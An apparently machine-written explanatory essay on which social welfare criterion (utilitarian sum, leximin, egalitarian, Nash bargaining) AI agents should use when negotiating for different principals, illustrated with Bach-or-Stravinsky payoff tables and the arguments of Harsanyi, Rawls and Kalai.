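# Which Social Welfare Criterion Should AI Agents Apply in Mixed-Motive Interactions?

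## Mixed-motive interactions and the choice among cooperative outcomes

A social welfare criterion is a rule that ranks outcomes from the standpoint of all the parties together. Economists and philosophers have long used such rules to judge taxes, public projects and the division of goods. The rules have a new use with AI agents, which are software systems that act with some independence on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues treat these agents as market participants that search, negotiate and transact for their principals. Two agents with different principals can often cooperate in several ways, each favouring a different principal, and a welfare criterion is one means of choosing among them.

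In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long market in which agents running on its Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees, with no human intervention once bargaining began. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The company also ran parallel versions of the market with different models. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when the seller's agent ran on the stronger model and for $38, to the same buyer, when it ran on the weaker one. Both sides agreed to both prices, so either price was presumably better for each of them than no sale, but the price determined which employee kept the $27 difference.

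### Payoffs, equilibrium and the disagreement point

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, describes such situations with payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves a party's aims, whatever they are. A payoff profile lists each party's payoff, so (4,1) means 4 for the first party and 1 for the second. When the outcome depends on chance, the payoff is an average weighted by probability, so an even chance of 4 or 2 is worth 3. The payoffs below belong to the principals, and the agents pursue them faithfully.

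Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling’s Strategy of Conflict*, defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction of every player's strategy in which each strategy is the best reply to the others. If everyone believed a prediction without this property, at least one player would have reason to do something else.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no party can gain without another losing. This criterion rules out waste but does not limit how unequally the gains are divided, so an outcome that gives everything to one party can satisfy it. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they do not cooperate. In the bicycle case, the seller keeps a broken bicycle and the buyer keeps the cash.

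Schelling (1980), in *Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), adopted the name "mixed-motive game" for situations in which the players are both partners and competitors. Such games lie between pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and pure common interest. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, hold that the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed-motive. They expect the same of interactions among AI agents that serve their users well, because the users' interests partly clash. They count any outcome of such an interaction that is not Pareto-optimal as conflict, including lawsuits and the exhaustion of natural resources.

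### Dilemmas and bargaining problems

In some mixed-motive interactions, the cooperative outcome is obvious. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a social dilemma, in which selfish incentives conflict with the common good. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose that each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would do better if both cooperated.

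General standards of good play, such as equilibrium and Pareto-optimality, do not guarantee the better outcome. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) observes that, in a dilemma with these totals, a designer who asks only that the agents reach equilibrium has in effect chosen a total payoff of 2 over a total of 6. Pareto-optimality rules out mutual defection, but *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that it allows both mutual cooperation and the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other.

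Mutual cooperation still stands out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that some definitions of the game require the payoff from mutual cooperation to be at least the average of the lone defector's and the lone cooperator's payoffs. Here mutual cooperation gives each player 3, while taking turns exploiting each other would give each an average of 2.5. The dilemma is hard because the players are tempted to defect. Once a contract or the prospect of future dealings has removed that temptation, they have little left to disagree about.

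*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) uses the term "bargaining problem" for a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the parties rank differently. In Schelling's illustration, Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty are on separate trains and can't communicate. Both win a prize if they get off at the same station, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty more at another. The difficulty is that they disagree about which station to choose, though neither wants to cheat once they have settled on one.

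Parties can struggle to choose the same option even when their interests coincide. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on the American rule for giving way to an emergency vehicle (move right) and another on the Indian rule (move left). The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. In a bargaining problem, each side also has a motive to hold out for the option it prefers. A single situation can contain both a dilemma and a bargaining problem. Firms that fish the same lake are each tempted to overfish, and there are also many ways to divide the necessary cuts in their catch.

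### The running example

Stastny and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small game, a variant of Bach or Stravinsky in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Agent 1 chooses a row and agent 2 a column, and each cell gives the payoff profile for their principals.

| | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays B | (4,1) | (0,0) |
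| Agent 1 plays S | (0,0) | (2,2) |

The disagreement point is (0,0), the result of a mismatch. Both matches are equilibria, since an agent that switched alone would get its principal 0. Both are also Pareto-optimal, because moving from B to S lowers the first principal's payoff by 2, and moving back lowers the second principal's by 1. In the only other equilibrium, the agents randomise independently, with agent 1 playing B with probability 2/3 and agent 2 with probability 1/3. They mismatch with probability 5/9, and the expected profile is about (1.33, 0.67), which is worse for both principals than either match.

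Equilibrium reasoning alone does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Myerson shows what can, using a game in which two players may each claim a valuable asset or defer. If both claim it, they fight and both are harmed. The game has an equilibrium in which player 1 claims and player 2 defers, and another in which the roles are reversed. A shared idea of who is entitled to the asset can lead the players to one of these equilibria. Even a purely selfish player will go along with it, because claiming against a rival who is sure to claim only leads to a harmful fight. By the same logic, a shared welfare criterion could guide agents that serve only their own principals.

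However, this is not an argument for one criterion over another. Myerson recalls that when theorists sought a single rational rule for selecting equilibria, Schelling answered that any theorist's rule becomes self-enforcing once everyone accepts it. Hammond and colleagues add that it is contentious whether the "right" equilibrium can always be identified.

### What each criterion selects

V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' payoffs, and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point. An agent's gain is V − d. In the running example, both disagreement payoffs are zero, so gains equal payoffs. The table also includes an option in which both agents see the same fair coin flip and both play B on heads and S on tails. They never mismatch, and their expected payoffs are (3, 1.5).

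| Criterion | What it maximises | Both play B: (4,1) | Both play S: (2,2) | Shared coin: (3, 1.5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | V₁ + V₂ | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | B |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂ | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | S |
| Leximin | the lowest payoff, then the next lowest | 1, then 4 | 2, then 2 | 1.5, then 3 | S |
| Nash bargaining | (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | coin |

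The coin does not have to be fair. If it lands on B with probability p, the profile is (2 + 2p, 2 − p). The sum is then 4 + p, which is largest when the agents always play B. The smaller payoff is 2 − p, which is largest when they always play S. The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is largest at p = ½. Without a shared coin, the product is 4 whether the agents match on B or on S, so it does not favor either outcome.

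Stastny and colleagues also list the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. This rule also selects the fair coin, since 3 is three-quarters of 4 and 1.5 is three-quarters of 2.

The egalitarian criterion and leximin agree here only because the disagreement payoffs are zero. If agent 1's principal instead had an alternative worth 1 when the agents fail to match, the sum would still select B, and leximin would still select S because it compares payoffs rather than gains. But the egalitarian criterion would now select a lottery with a 1/3 chance of B and a 2/3 chance of S, which gives expected payoffs of about (2.67, 1.67) and equal gains of about 1.67. The product would select a lottery with a 3/4 chance of B, which gives (3.5, 1.25). Under both of these criteria, a better outside option gives its owner a higher expected payoff.

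Leximin also differs from a preference for equal payoffs. Endriss and Maudet's *Welfare Engineering in Multiagent Systems* gives an example in which Bob holds a glass worth 3 to him and Mary holds a bottle of wine worth 7 to her. If they swap, Bob has 12 and Mary has 5. The swap widens the gap between them from 4 to 7, but leximin favours it because the lower payoff rises from 3 to 5. If the starting allocation is treated as the disagreement point, the egalitarian criterion rejects the swap because Mary's gain is −2.

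### Why symmetric games hide the problem

In the standard Bach or Stravinsky game, the two matching outcomes are worth (3,2) and (2,3). The game is symmetric, meaning that the mirror image of every available payoff profile is also available. Choosing between the two matches with a shared fair coin gives each party an expected payoff of 2.5. The sum is 5 for all three options, but the coin raises the smaller payoff from 2 to 2.5 and the product from 6 to 6.25. The coin is best or tied for best on every criterion in the table.

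An impartial criterion, one that ignores which party is which, must rank a profile equal to its mirror image. If the criterion also never ranks an even mixture of two equally good profiles below them, the fair coin is at least as good as either match. This second condition is needed, although Stastny and colleagues say that all impartial welfare functions recommend the coin. For example, Endriss and Maudet discuss an "elitist" ordering that is impartial but measures a society by its happiest member. On expected payoffs, it ranks a match that gives one party 3 above a coin toss that gives each party 2.5.

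Tests on symmetric games therefore reveal little about which criterion an agent follows. If one developer adopted the sum and another the minimum, their agents could settle every symmetric game with a coin flip, and the developers would discover the difference only in an asymmetric game. In the running example, the coin flip is optimal under neither criterion, because its total of 4.5 falls short of 5 and its minimum of 1.5 falls short of 2.

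### Who faces the choice, and what they already agree on

Whoever trains or instructs the agents is the first to choose a criterion. Stastny and colleagues consider two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and deploy them without coordinating. In their training experiments, cooperation dropped sharply when the systems followed different criteria. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) lists supply contracts, wireless spectrum, legal disputes and diplomacy among the fields where AI agents increasingly act as intermediaries. Endriss and Maudet ask which principles an agent's owner would accept for an artificial society before sending the agent to negotiate in it.

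People who build tests for agents face the choice too. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) had agents running on five language models bargain through 160 buying and selling tasks. The agents nearly always reached a deal, but on average the deals captured only 57 to 67 per cent of the largest possible joint surplus, depending on the model. At most 8.9 per cent of any model's deals were both close to Pareto-optimal and reasonably balanced.

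Payoffs in this setting are in money, and a higher price gives the seller exactly what the buyer loses, so the total is the same at every price. A benchmark that graded by the sum would therefore treat a lopsided deal and an even one as equally good. Liu and colleagues instead grade deals with a normalised Nash product, which is four times the buyer's share of the largest possible surplus times the seller's share. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the two sides realise the whole surplus and split it equally.

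Nearly all sides accept two requirements. Under Pareto-optimality, a criterion never selects an outcome if another would make someone better off and no one worse off. Impartiality means that swapping the parties' names leaves the ranking unchanged. Stastny and colleagues describe both as relatively uncontroversial in the literature on welfare functions, but anyone who thinks an agent should serve only its principal will reject impartiality as a rule for the agent's conduct.

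Together the requirements determine which outcome to choose in some games. Stastny and colleagues imagine a game with two equilibria, whose payoffs are (15,10) and (1,11). Both are Pareto-optimal, and the second party prefers (1,11). But under impartiality, (1,11) is as good as (11,1), and (15,10) is better than (11,1) for both parties. Any criterion that meets both requirements must therefore select (15,10).

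We can test any pair of profiles the same way, by sorting each from lowest to highest and comparing them place by place. Here (10,15) beats (1,11) in both places. In the running example, the sorted profiles are (2,2) for S and (1,4) for B, so S is ahead in the first place and B in the second. Neither requirement determines how large a lead in the second place makes up for a loss in the first.

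## The utilitarian view: maximise the sum of payoffs

The utilitarian criterion makes this trade-off at a rate of one to one, so it selects B in the running example. The early utilitarians gave little reason for adding payoffs rather than combining them in some other way. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that Jeremy Bentham told readers to sum the good and bad effects on each person but never defended doing so. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi gave two defences, both starting from how people should choose under uncertainty.

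### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking*, treated a moral judgement as the preference of an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, require this observer to be rational and sympathetic. She is rational in that she ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the numbers she attaches to outcomes. She is sympathetic in that, if she knew she would take Ann's place, with Ann's tastes, she would rank prospects as Ann does.

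In the running example, playing B gives this observer an even chance of 4 or 1, for an expected payoff of 2.5, while playing S gives her 2 for certain. With any number of parties, her expected payoff is the total divided by that number, so she always prefers the largest total. This assumes that a payoff of 1 is worth the same to her whichever party she turns out to be. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment to defend putting the worst-off first, a conclusion that Harsanyi attacked.

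### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reached a sum without the observer. In Greaves's version, the theorem has three premises:

- Each party ranks prospects by expected utility.
- The social ranking, which orders prospects from the standpoint of all the parties, does so too.
- If every party finds one prospect at least as good as another, the social ranking agrees. If some party also finds it strictly better, the social ranking puts it strictly higher. (This is a Pareto condition applied to lotteries.)

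It follows that the social ranking orders prospects by a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, with positive weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with an example about dividing fruit between two people, and the same steps work with the running example's payoffs. Suppose two prospects depend on a fair coin. The first gives (4,1) on heads and (0,0) on tails. The second gives (4,0) on heads and (0,1) on tails. In both, principal 1 has an even chance of 4 or 0, and principal 2 has an even chance of 1 or 0. Neither has any reason to prefer one prospect, so by the Pareto condition the two are equally good. Let W be social value, with W(0,0) = 0. Since the social ranking follows the expected value of W, ½W(4,1) = ½W(4,0) + ½W(0,1), and therefore W(4,1) = W(4,0) + W(0,1).

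Social value is thus the sum of one part for each principal. When only principal 1's payoff varies, the Pareto condition requires the social ranking to match principal 1's own ranking of lotteries, so W(4,0) = 4w₁ for some weight w₁. The same holds for principal 2, so W(4,1) = 4w₁ + w₂. The proof uses profiles, such as (4,0), that the game does not contain. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept this because an ethical theory can consider merely possible situations.

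The other criteria have to break one of the premises. The Nash product ranks B and S equal but ranks a fair coin flip between them higher. No ranking by expected utility can do this, because it must treat an even chance of two equally good outcomes as exactly as good as either. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out more generally that no social ranking of this kind yields the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Someone who thinks a coin flip is fairer than favouring one party will take this as a reason to reject the second premise. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), who defend Harsanyi in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, still regard doubts about expected utility for a social observer as serious. Much of the case for the sum depends on whether giving each party a chance has value in itself.

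*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the Pareto condition still produce a ranking close to a weighted sum. A more practical limit is that the parties must agree on the probabilities, as the essay *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* points out. Two trading agents that forecast prices differently do not. Peitler and Schlag cite a proof by Philippe Mongin that, when beliefs differ, a social ranking cannot satisfy both expected utility and the Pareto condition.

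### Many interactions with changing roles

Harsanyi's observer only imagines having an equal chance of being in each agent's position, but agents that interact often can actually have that chance. Suppose a coin flip before each round of the running example determines which agent chooses the row and which the column, and each agent receives the payoff for its role.

| Rule | Payoff in the row role | Payoff in the column role | Expected payoff |
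|---|---|---|---|
| Always play B | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Always play S | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Flip a shared coin each round | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Before the roles are known, both principals do best under the rule that maximises the sum, even if each cares only about itself. Neither has to compare its payoffs with the other's, because each weighs its own payoff in one role against its payoff in the other role.

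Luck matters less over more rounds. After one round of B, a principal has a 50 per cent chance of having less than it would under S. After 10 rounds the chance is about 17 per cent, and after 100 it is about 0.04 per cent. The roles do not have to balance exactly. A principal that has the row role in a share q of the rounds averages 1 + 3q under B, compared with 2 under S, so both principals gain from B as long as each has the row role more than a third of the time.

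The argument fails for a party stuck in the worse role, such as a small supplier whose agent always faces the same dominant buyer. It also holds only if the parties keep to the rule once they know their roles. In any round, the column agent's principal would do better if both agents played S, and a principal that stops dealing after a few lucky rounds keeps its gains.

### Why the sum became the default

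Researchers in multi-agent learning, who train agents to act alongside other learning agents, often use the sum without much argument. Stastny and colleagues built their experiments on an earlier tit-for-tat algorithm by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, which learned to cooperate by maximising the sum. Researchers use the sum partly because it is convenient. A learning agent maximises a stream of rewards, and adding two such streams makes another, so a designer can train on the total with an ordinary algorithm. The product of two expected payoffs does not split into step-by-step rewards in this way.

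The sum is just as common in value aggregation, which combines different people's preferences into one objective. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, call adding up utilities the most commonly accepted method across several fields and say researchers often use it unreflectively. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages stakeholders' preferences about who should receive donor hearts, after putting them on a common scale. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, do justify their choice of average utility as the target for aligning language models, citing Harsanyi's theorem.

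Standard training can fail to maximise the sum of payoffs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under ideal conditions, this method ranks answers by how often a random person prefers them to a random alternative. The ranking almost entirely ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70 per cent of users mildly prefer one option and the rest strongly prefer the other. If each person in the majority gains 1 from the majority's option and everyone else loses 10, average utility falls by 2.3, yet the standard method still picks that option.

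### When one party gets almost nothing

Maximising the sum puts no limit on inequality. Moore and colleagues asked people to choose among proposals that cut the cost of a medical visit for three groups of equal size. One proposal saved the groups $1, $101 and $101, and another saved each group $51. The totals are $203 and $153, so maximising the sum means choosing the less equal proposal. When two agents bargain over a price, every price gives the same total, so the criterion doesn't favour an equal split. In some games, maximising the sum leaves a party with less than it could secure without cooperating.

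Utilitarians have long replied that money and goods bring diminishing benefits, so an extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one. Suppose each group's benefit is the square root of its saving in dollars. The lopsided proposal is then worth about 21.1 and the equal one about 21.4, so the equal proposal has the higher total even though equality itself adds nothing to it. But this reply only works when the payoffs are in money or goods. In the running example, the payoffs already measure how well each outcome serves a principal's aims, so they include any diminishing benefit and B still has the higher sum.

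Another reply is to add a floor to individual payoffs. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives training methods that maximise the sum subject to limits on the harm to any individual or group. If each principal in the running example had to get at least 1.5, the best permitted option would be the fair coin, with a total of 4.5. This is a concession, though, because the goal of maximising the sum doesn't justify having a floor or setting it at 1.5.

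### Side payments

Side payments are a better answer where they are possible. Suppose both agents play B and principal 1 then pays principal 2 an amount t, which both value at the same constant rate. The payoffs become (4 − t, 1 + t). Any payment between 1 and 2 leaves both principals at least as well off as S would. A payment of 1.5 gives (2.5, 2.5), which maximises the smaller payoff and the product of the payoffs while keeping the total at 5.

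Under these conditions all the criteria agree that the agents should create the largest total. Any remaining disagreement is about the payment, which maximising the sum does not settle because the sum is 5 whatever the payment. If principal 1 had an alternative worth 1, the egalitarian and Nash criteria would both select a payment of 1, for a profile of (3, 2), while leximin would still select (2.5, 2.5). Someone who adopts the sum therefore needs a second rule for dividing the total, or has to leave the division to bargaining.

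Principal 1 must also be able to afford the payment. If it can pay only 0.5, playing B leaves principal 2 with 1.5, less than the 2 it would get from S, so the two principals still prefer different outcomes. A payment can also be worth less to the recipient than to the payer, for example when a firm compensates a partner with services that the partner has little use for. If each unit that principal 1 gives up is worth less than half a unit to principal 2, no payment makes B at least as good as S for both. The payment must also be enforceable, because once both agents have played B in a single encounter, principal 1 gains by not paying, unless a contract binds it or a third party already holds the money.

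Some settings rule out payment. Most countries ban the sale of organs, so a transplant system cannot compensate the patient who waits longer. Officials may not lawfully accept money for a favourable decision, and an agent may have authority to schedule meetings but not to spend. In such cases, the choice between B and S again depends on which criterion is applied.

### When one party has intense stakes

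A party with very large payoffs can decide the outcome almost alone. If principal 1's payoffs were 100 times larger, the option with the highest sum would nearly always be the one principal 1 prefers. Moore and colleagues call this bias toward the strong opinions of small groups "fanaticism". In the extreme case, which philosophers call a utility monster, one party gains so much from every resource that maximising the sum means giving it everything. The philosopher Jake Nebel notes that Harsanyi's premises alone do not imply such monsters. Deriving them requires a further assumption, such as payoffs with no upper limit.

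Utilitarians reply that how strongly people prefer an option should count. Peitler and Schlag retell an example by David Pearce in which four children each get 1,001 toys under one option and 1,000 under the other. A fifth child dies under the first option and is cured under the second. Four of the five children prefer the first option, but almost anyone would choose the second.

The reply is persuasive when an observer can see what is at stake, but weaker when agents report their own stakes, because an agent could exaggerate to win. Putting every party's payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 limits the effect of exaggeration, but it can erase real differences. If the scale covers only the two options in Pearce's example, each child's preferred option scores 1 and the toys win by 4 to 1. Peitler and Schlag show that the scale can instead include outcomes that are conceivable but not on offer, such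 as the death of one of the other children. The extra toy then adds almost nothing to a child's score, so the cure wins.

### Where the weights come from

Harsanyi's theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't determine their values. In the running example, a weighted sum selects B if w₂ is less than twice w₁, and S if w₂ is more than twice w₁. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights from a further premise, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This premise makes sense only if well-being is comparable between people. Rescaling each principal's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 also sets the weights, but here it produces a tie, because B gives the principals 1 and ½ and S gives them ½ and 1.

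The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. The utilities in the theorem are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, numbers whose averages match a party's ranking of lotteries. Sen argued that these numbers need not measure how well off anyone is, and called the result "primarily a representation theorem". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome in which two people each have 5 units of well-being with one in which they have 10 and 0. Total well-being is the same in both. But if people are averse to risk in well-being, so that their utility is the square root of their well-being, total utility is about 4.5 in the first and 3.2 in the second. Harsanyi's premises would then support giving extra weight to the worse-off rather than classical utilitarianism.

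Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not refer to an exact quantity. She compares it to calling one box twice the size of another, which could refer to the length of its sides or to its volume. On her view, Harsanyi chose a reasonable way to make a vague idea precise, and the dispute is largely about words. Fleurbaey and Mongin answer with a proof about an observer who already ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total well-being. They assume that this ranking can extend to lotteries in line with Harsanyi's premises, and show that the observer's measures of well-being must then be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Anyone else who accepts the premises must therefore maximise a weighted sum of well-being. But Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that the weights may be unequal, and call this a weakness from a utilitarian perspective.

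The designer of an AI agent does not have to settle all of this dispute. If the agents maximise expected payoffs, those payoffs are already von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so the theorem applies whether or not the payoffs measure welfare. The designer still has to choose the weights, and in the running example, doubling one weight gives S the same weighted sum as B.

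## The egalitarian and leximin view: put the worst-off first

A rule can give all the weight to whichever party would be worst off in each outcome, instead of fixing the weights in advance. In the running example, this selects S. Several rules do this, and they differ from simply requiring equal payoffs.

### Equal payoffs, maximin and leximin

Suppose the agents of two firms can agree on one of four deals, and each firm gets 0 if they fail to agree.

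| Deal | Smaller payoff | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| (7,5) | 5 | 35 | 12 |
| (10,4) | 4 | 40 | 14 |
| (14,1) | 1 | 14 | 15 |

A rule requiring equal payoffs would select (3,3), although both firms prefer (7,5). *Cardinal Welfarism* (Moulin, 2002) describes this conflict as a trade-off between equality and efficiency. Maximin resolves it by selecting (7,5), the outcome with the largest minimum payoff. Maximising the product of payoffs selects (10,4), and maximising their sum selects (14,1).

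Maximin compares outcomes only by their lowest payoff. With three parties, it ranks (1,3,9) and (1,5,5) equal because the lowest payoff in both is 1. It also ranks (1,3,9) equal to (1,3,3), so it can select an outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal. When the lowest payoffs are equal, leximin compares the second-lowest, so it selects (1,5,5) over (1,3,9). Maximizing either the sum (13 to 11) or the product (27 to 25) would select (1,3,9). Leximin thus lets the second party's gain of 2 outweigh the third party's loss of 4, although neither of them is the worst off.

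### Rawls's original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own class, talents or aims. Harsanyi's impartial observer is in a similar position, but she assumes an equal chance of being anyone and so maximises the average. Rawls held that people in this "original position" have no sound basis for assigning probabilities and would guard against the worst position they might occupy. His "difference principle" therefore allows inequalities in income and wealth only if they benefit the least advantaged. Shenoy and Martin point out that Rawls also stated a version that, like leximin, considers the worst-off first, then the second worst-off, and so on.

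Rawls defended maximin for particular situations, where people can't estimate the odds, they can guarantee themselves a satisfactory outcome, and the alternatives might be intolerable. His main example of an intolerable outcome was a society that restricts a minority's religious or political freedom to raise average welfare. This argument supports guaranteed liberties more clearly than it supports maximin for income. Rawls himself thought the reasons for maximin were less decisive when the liberties are secure either way and only the rule for income and wealth is in dispute.

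Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insisted that maximin as a standard of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and defended the standard without relying on the rule. He later emphasised an argument from reciprocity. People who produce something together can start from equal division, such as (3,3) in the table. Moving to (7,5) benefits both. Moving on to (10,4) benefits the better-off firm at the other's expense, and the worse-off firm can reasonably ask why it should agree. Rawls drew a curve of this kind, on which the maximin point comes first, then the point with the largest product, then the one with the largest sum.

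### What Rawls meant the principle to govern

Rawls applied the difference principle to the "basic structure" of society, which includes its constitution, property law, markets and taxes. He measured people's prospects over a whole life, in "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. He did not expect parents, friends or private associations to follow the principle in their dealings with one another, and he left individual contracts to separate rules. He compared the principle to the draft in professional basketball, which keeps the league even over the years by letting the weakest teams pick new players first, but doesn't change how referees call each game.

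A single deal between two AI agents is more like the game than the draft. The payoffs measure how well one transaction serves each principal's aims, but they are a poor measure of either principal's prospects in life. Rawls's argument might apply to the laws that govern a market of agents, but it gives an agent no direct reason to apply maximin to each deal.

Endriss and Maudet use Rawls's thought experiment but don't adopt his conclusion. They think the right principles depend on what an agent society is for. Egalitarian principles may suit agents that share an observation satellite their owners jointly paid for, but seem to have little relevance to online commerce between strangers. If a principal expects to take each role equally often, it has reason to prefer maximizing the sum of utilities. Maximin becomes more attractive when a principal can't tell how often it will have the worse role,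 or can't survive having it.

### From two-party disputes to leximin

Another argument for leximin needs no original position. It begins with a dispute between two parties, one of whom is worse off than the other whichever way the dispute goes, while everyone else is indifferent. Under a condition called Hammond equity, after the economist Peter Hammond, the worse-off party always wins, even if it gains very little and the other loses a great deal. (Peter Hammond is not the Hammond of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.)

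This modest-looking condition has large consequences. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, showed that, under certain assumptions, a standard of equity that settles all such disputes must settle every other social choice as well. Two steps show how this works:

1. Hammond equity ranks (1.5, 3, 10) above (1, 10, 10). The change affects only the first two parties, and the worse-off of them gains.
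2. It ranks (2, 3, 3) above (1.5, 3, 10) for the same reason, with the third party now bearing the loss.

A consistent ranking must therefore put (2, 3, 3) above (1, 10, 10), even though the total falls from 21 to 8. Each additional loser requires only one more step, so the result holds for any number of losers.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that leximin is the only rule that combines Hammond equity with three other requirements. These are Pareto-optimality, impartiality, and the condition that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the payoffs in those two. Sen, in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, gives a closely related derivation.

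d'Aspremont and Gevers also found a route that does not assume Hammond equity. Suppose a ranking ignores indifferent parties and can use only the information of who is worse off than whom, without knowing by how much. If it also meets the other three requirements, it must side either with the worse-off in every two-party dispute or with the better-off in every one. Excluding the second possibility leaves leximin. If the ranking can instead compare the sizes of gains and losses but not who is worse off, the same three requirements lead to the sum.

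This makes leximin hard to avoid for anyone who accepts the premises, but it also shows where to object. In the first step above, one party gains 0.5 and another loses 7. Someone who thinks the loss could matter more has already rejected Hammond equity. d'Aspremont and Gevers call the condition extreme, and describe leximin as a kind of dictatorship by the lowest rank that the choice affects.

### Kalai's egalitarian bargaining solution

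Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied rules that compare parties' gains over the disagreement point, rather than their final payoffs as leximin does. His egalitarian solution starts at that point and raises every party's payoff by the same amount until no further equal increase is possible. If parties can always discard some of their payoff, this solution maximizes the smallest gain, so it satisfies the egalitarian criterion.

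The egalitarian solution's main attraction is monotonicity, which means that if new options appear and none disappears, nobody ends up with less. This holds because all parties receive the largest equal gain available, and adding options cannot shrink it. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended the idea to larger groups in which some members can cooperate without the rest. They showed that, given some other weak conditions, only egalitarian solutions are monotonic.

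An example from Moulin shows a problem that can arise under other rules. Jones and Smith each need two goods, A and B, in fixed proportions. For one unit of payoff, Jones needs half a unit of A and one unit of B, while Smith needs one unit of A and half a unit of B. With 12 units of each good, the egalitarian rule, maximizing the sum of payoffs and maximizing their product all give each person a payoff of 8. The example then adds 12 more units of B.

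| Rule | Jones and Smith before | Jones and Smith after |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (8,8) | (8,8) |
| Product | (8,8) | (12,6) |
| Sum | (8,8) | (24,0) |

Under the sum or the product, Smith would be better off if the delivery never came. A principal in Smith's position therefore has a reason to stop its agent from gaining access to new tools or trading partners, even when they would increase the total. The egalitarian rule removes that reason, although here the extra units go to waste.

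Requiring equal gains can also waste a resource that someone could use. In another of Moulin's examples, Ann, Bob and Chris want to play tennis. Ann is happy to hit a ball against a wall, but Bob and Chris only enjoy playing with someone else. If they have one racquet, only Ann can benefit, so strictly equal gains would mean that nobody uses it. Leximin avoids this waste by giving the racquet to Ann, who plays all the time. If they have two racquets, leximin has the three possible pairs take turns, so Ann plays only two-thirds of the time and is worse off than she was with one racquet.

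The economist Haruo Imai's leximin bargaining solution also avoids waste. It divides each party's gain by the most that party could have gained, then applies leximin to the results. With two parties, it gives the same result as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so in the running example it selects the fair coin rather than S.

### Equal gains or equal levels

The difference between gains and levels matters most when one party starts out richer. Moulin imagines two companies, managed by Ann and Bob, that share a shop and can run it in three ways. Their sales over a season, in thousands of dollars, would be as follows.

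| Way of running the shop | Ann's sales | Bob's sales |
|---|---|---|
| a | 60 | 80 |
| b | 50 | 110 |
| c | 30 | 150 |

The companies can divide the season among the three options but cannot pay each other. Ann sells less than Bob under every option, so leximin on levels selects *a* for the whole season, which is best for Ann and worst for Bob. Moulin instead measures gains from each company's lowest figure, 30 for Ann and 80 for Bob. If the shop runs as *a* for a quarter of the season and as *b* for the rest, each company gains 22.5 over its starting point, with sales of 52.5 for Ann and 102.5 for Bob.

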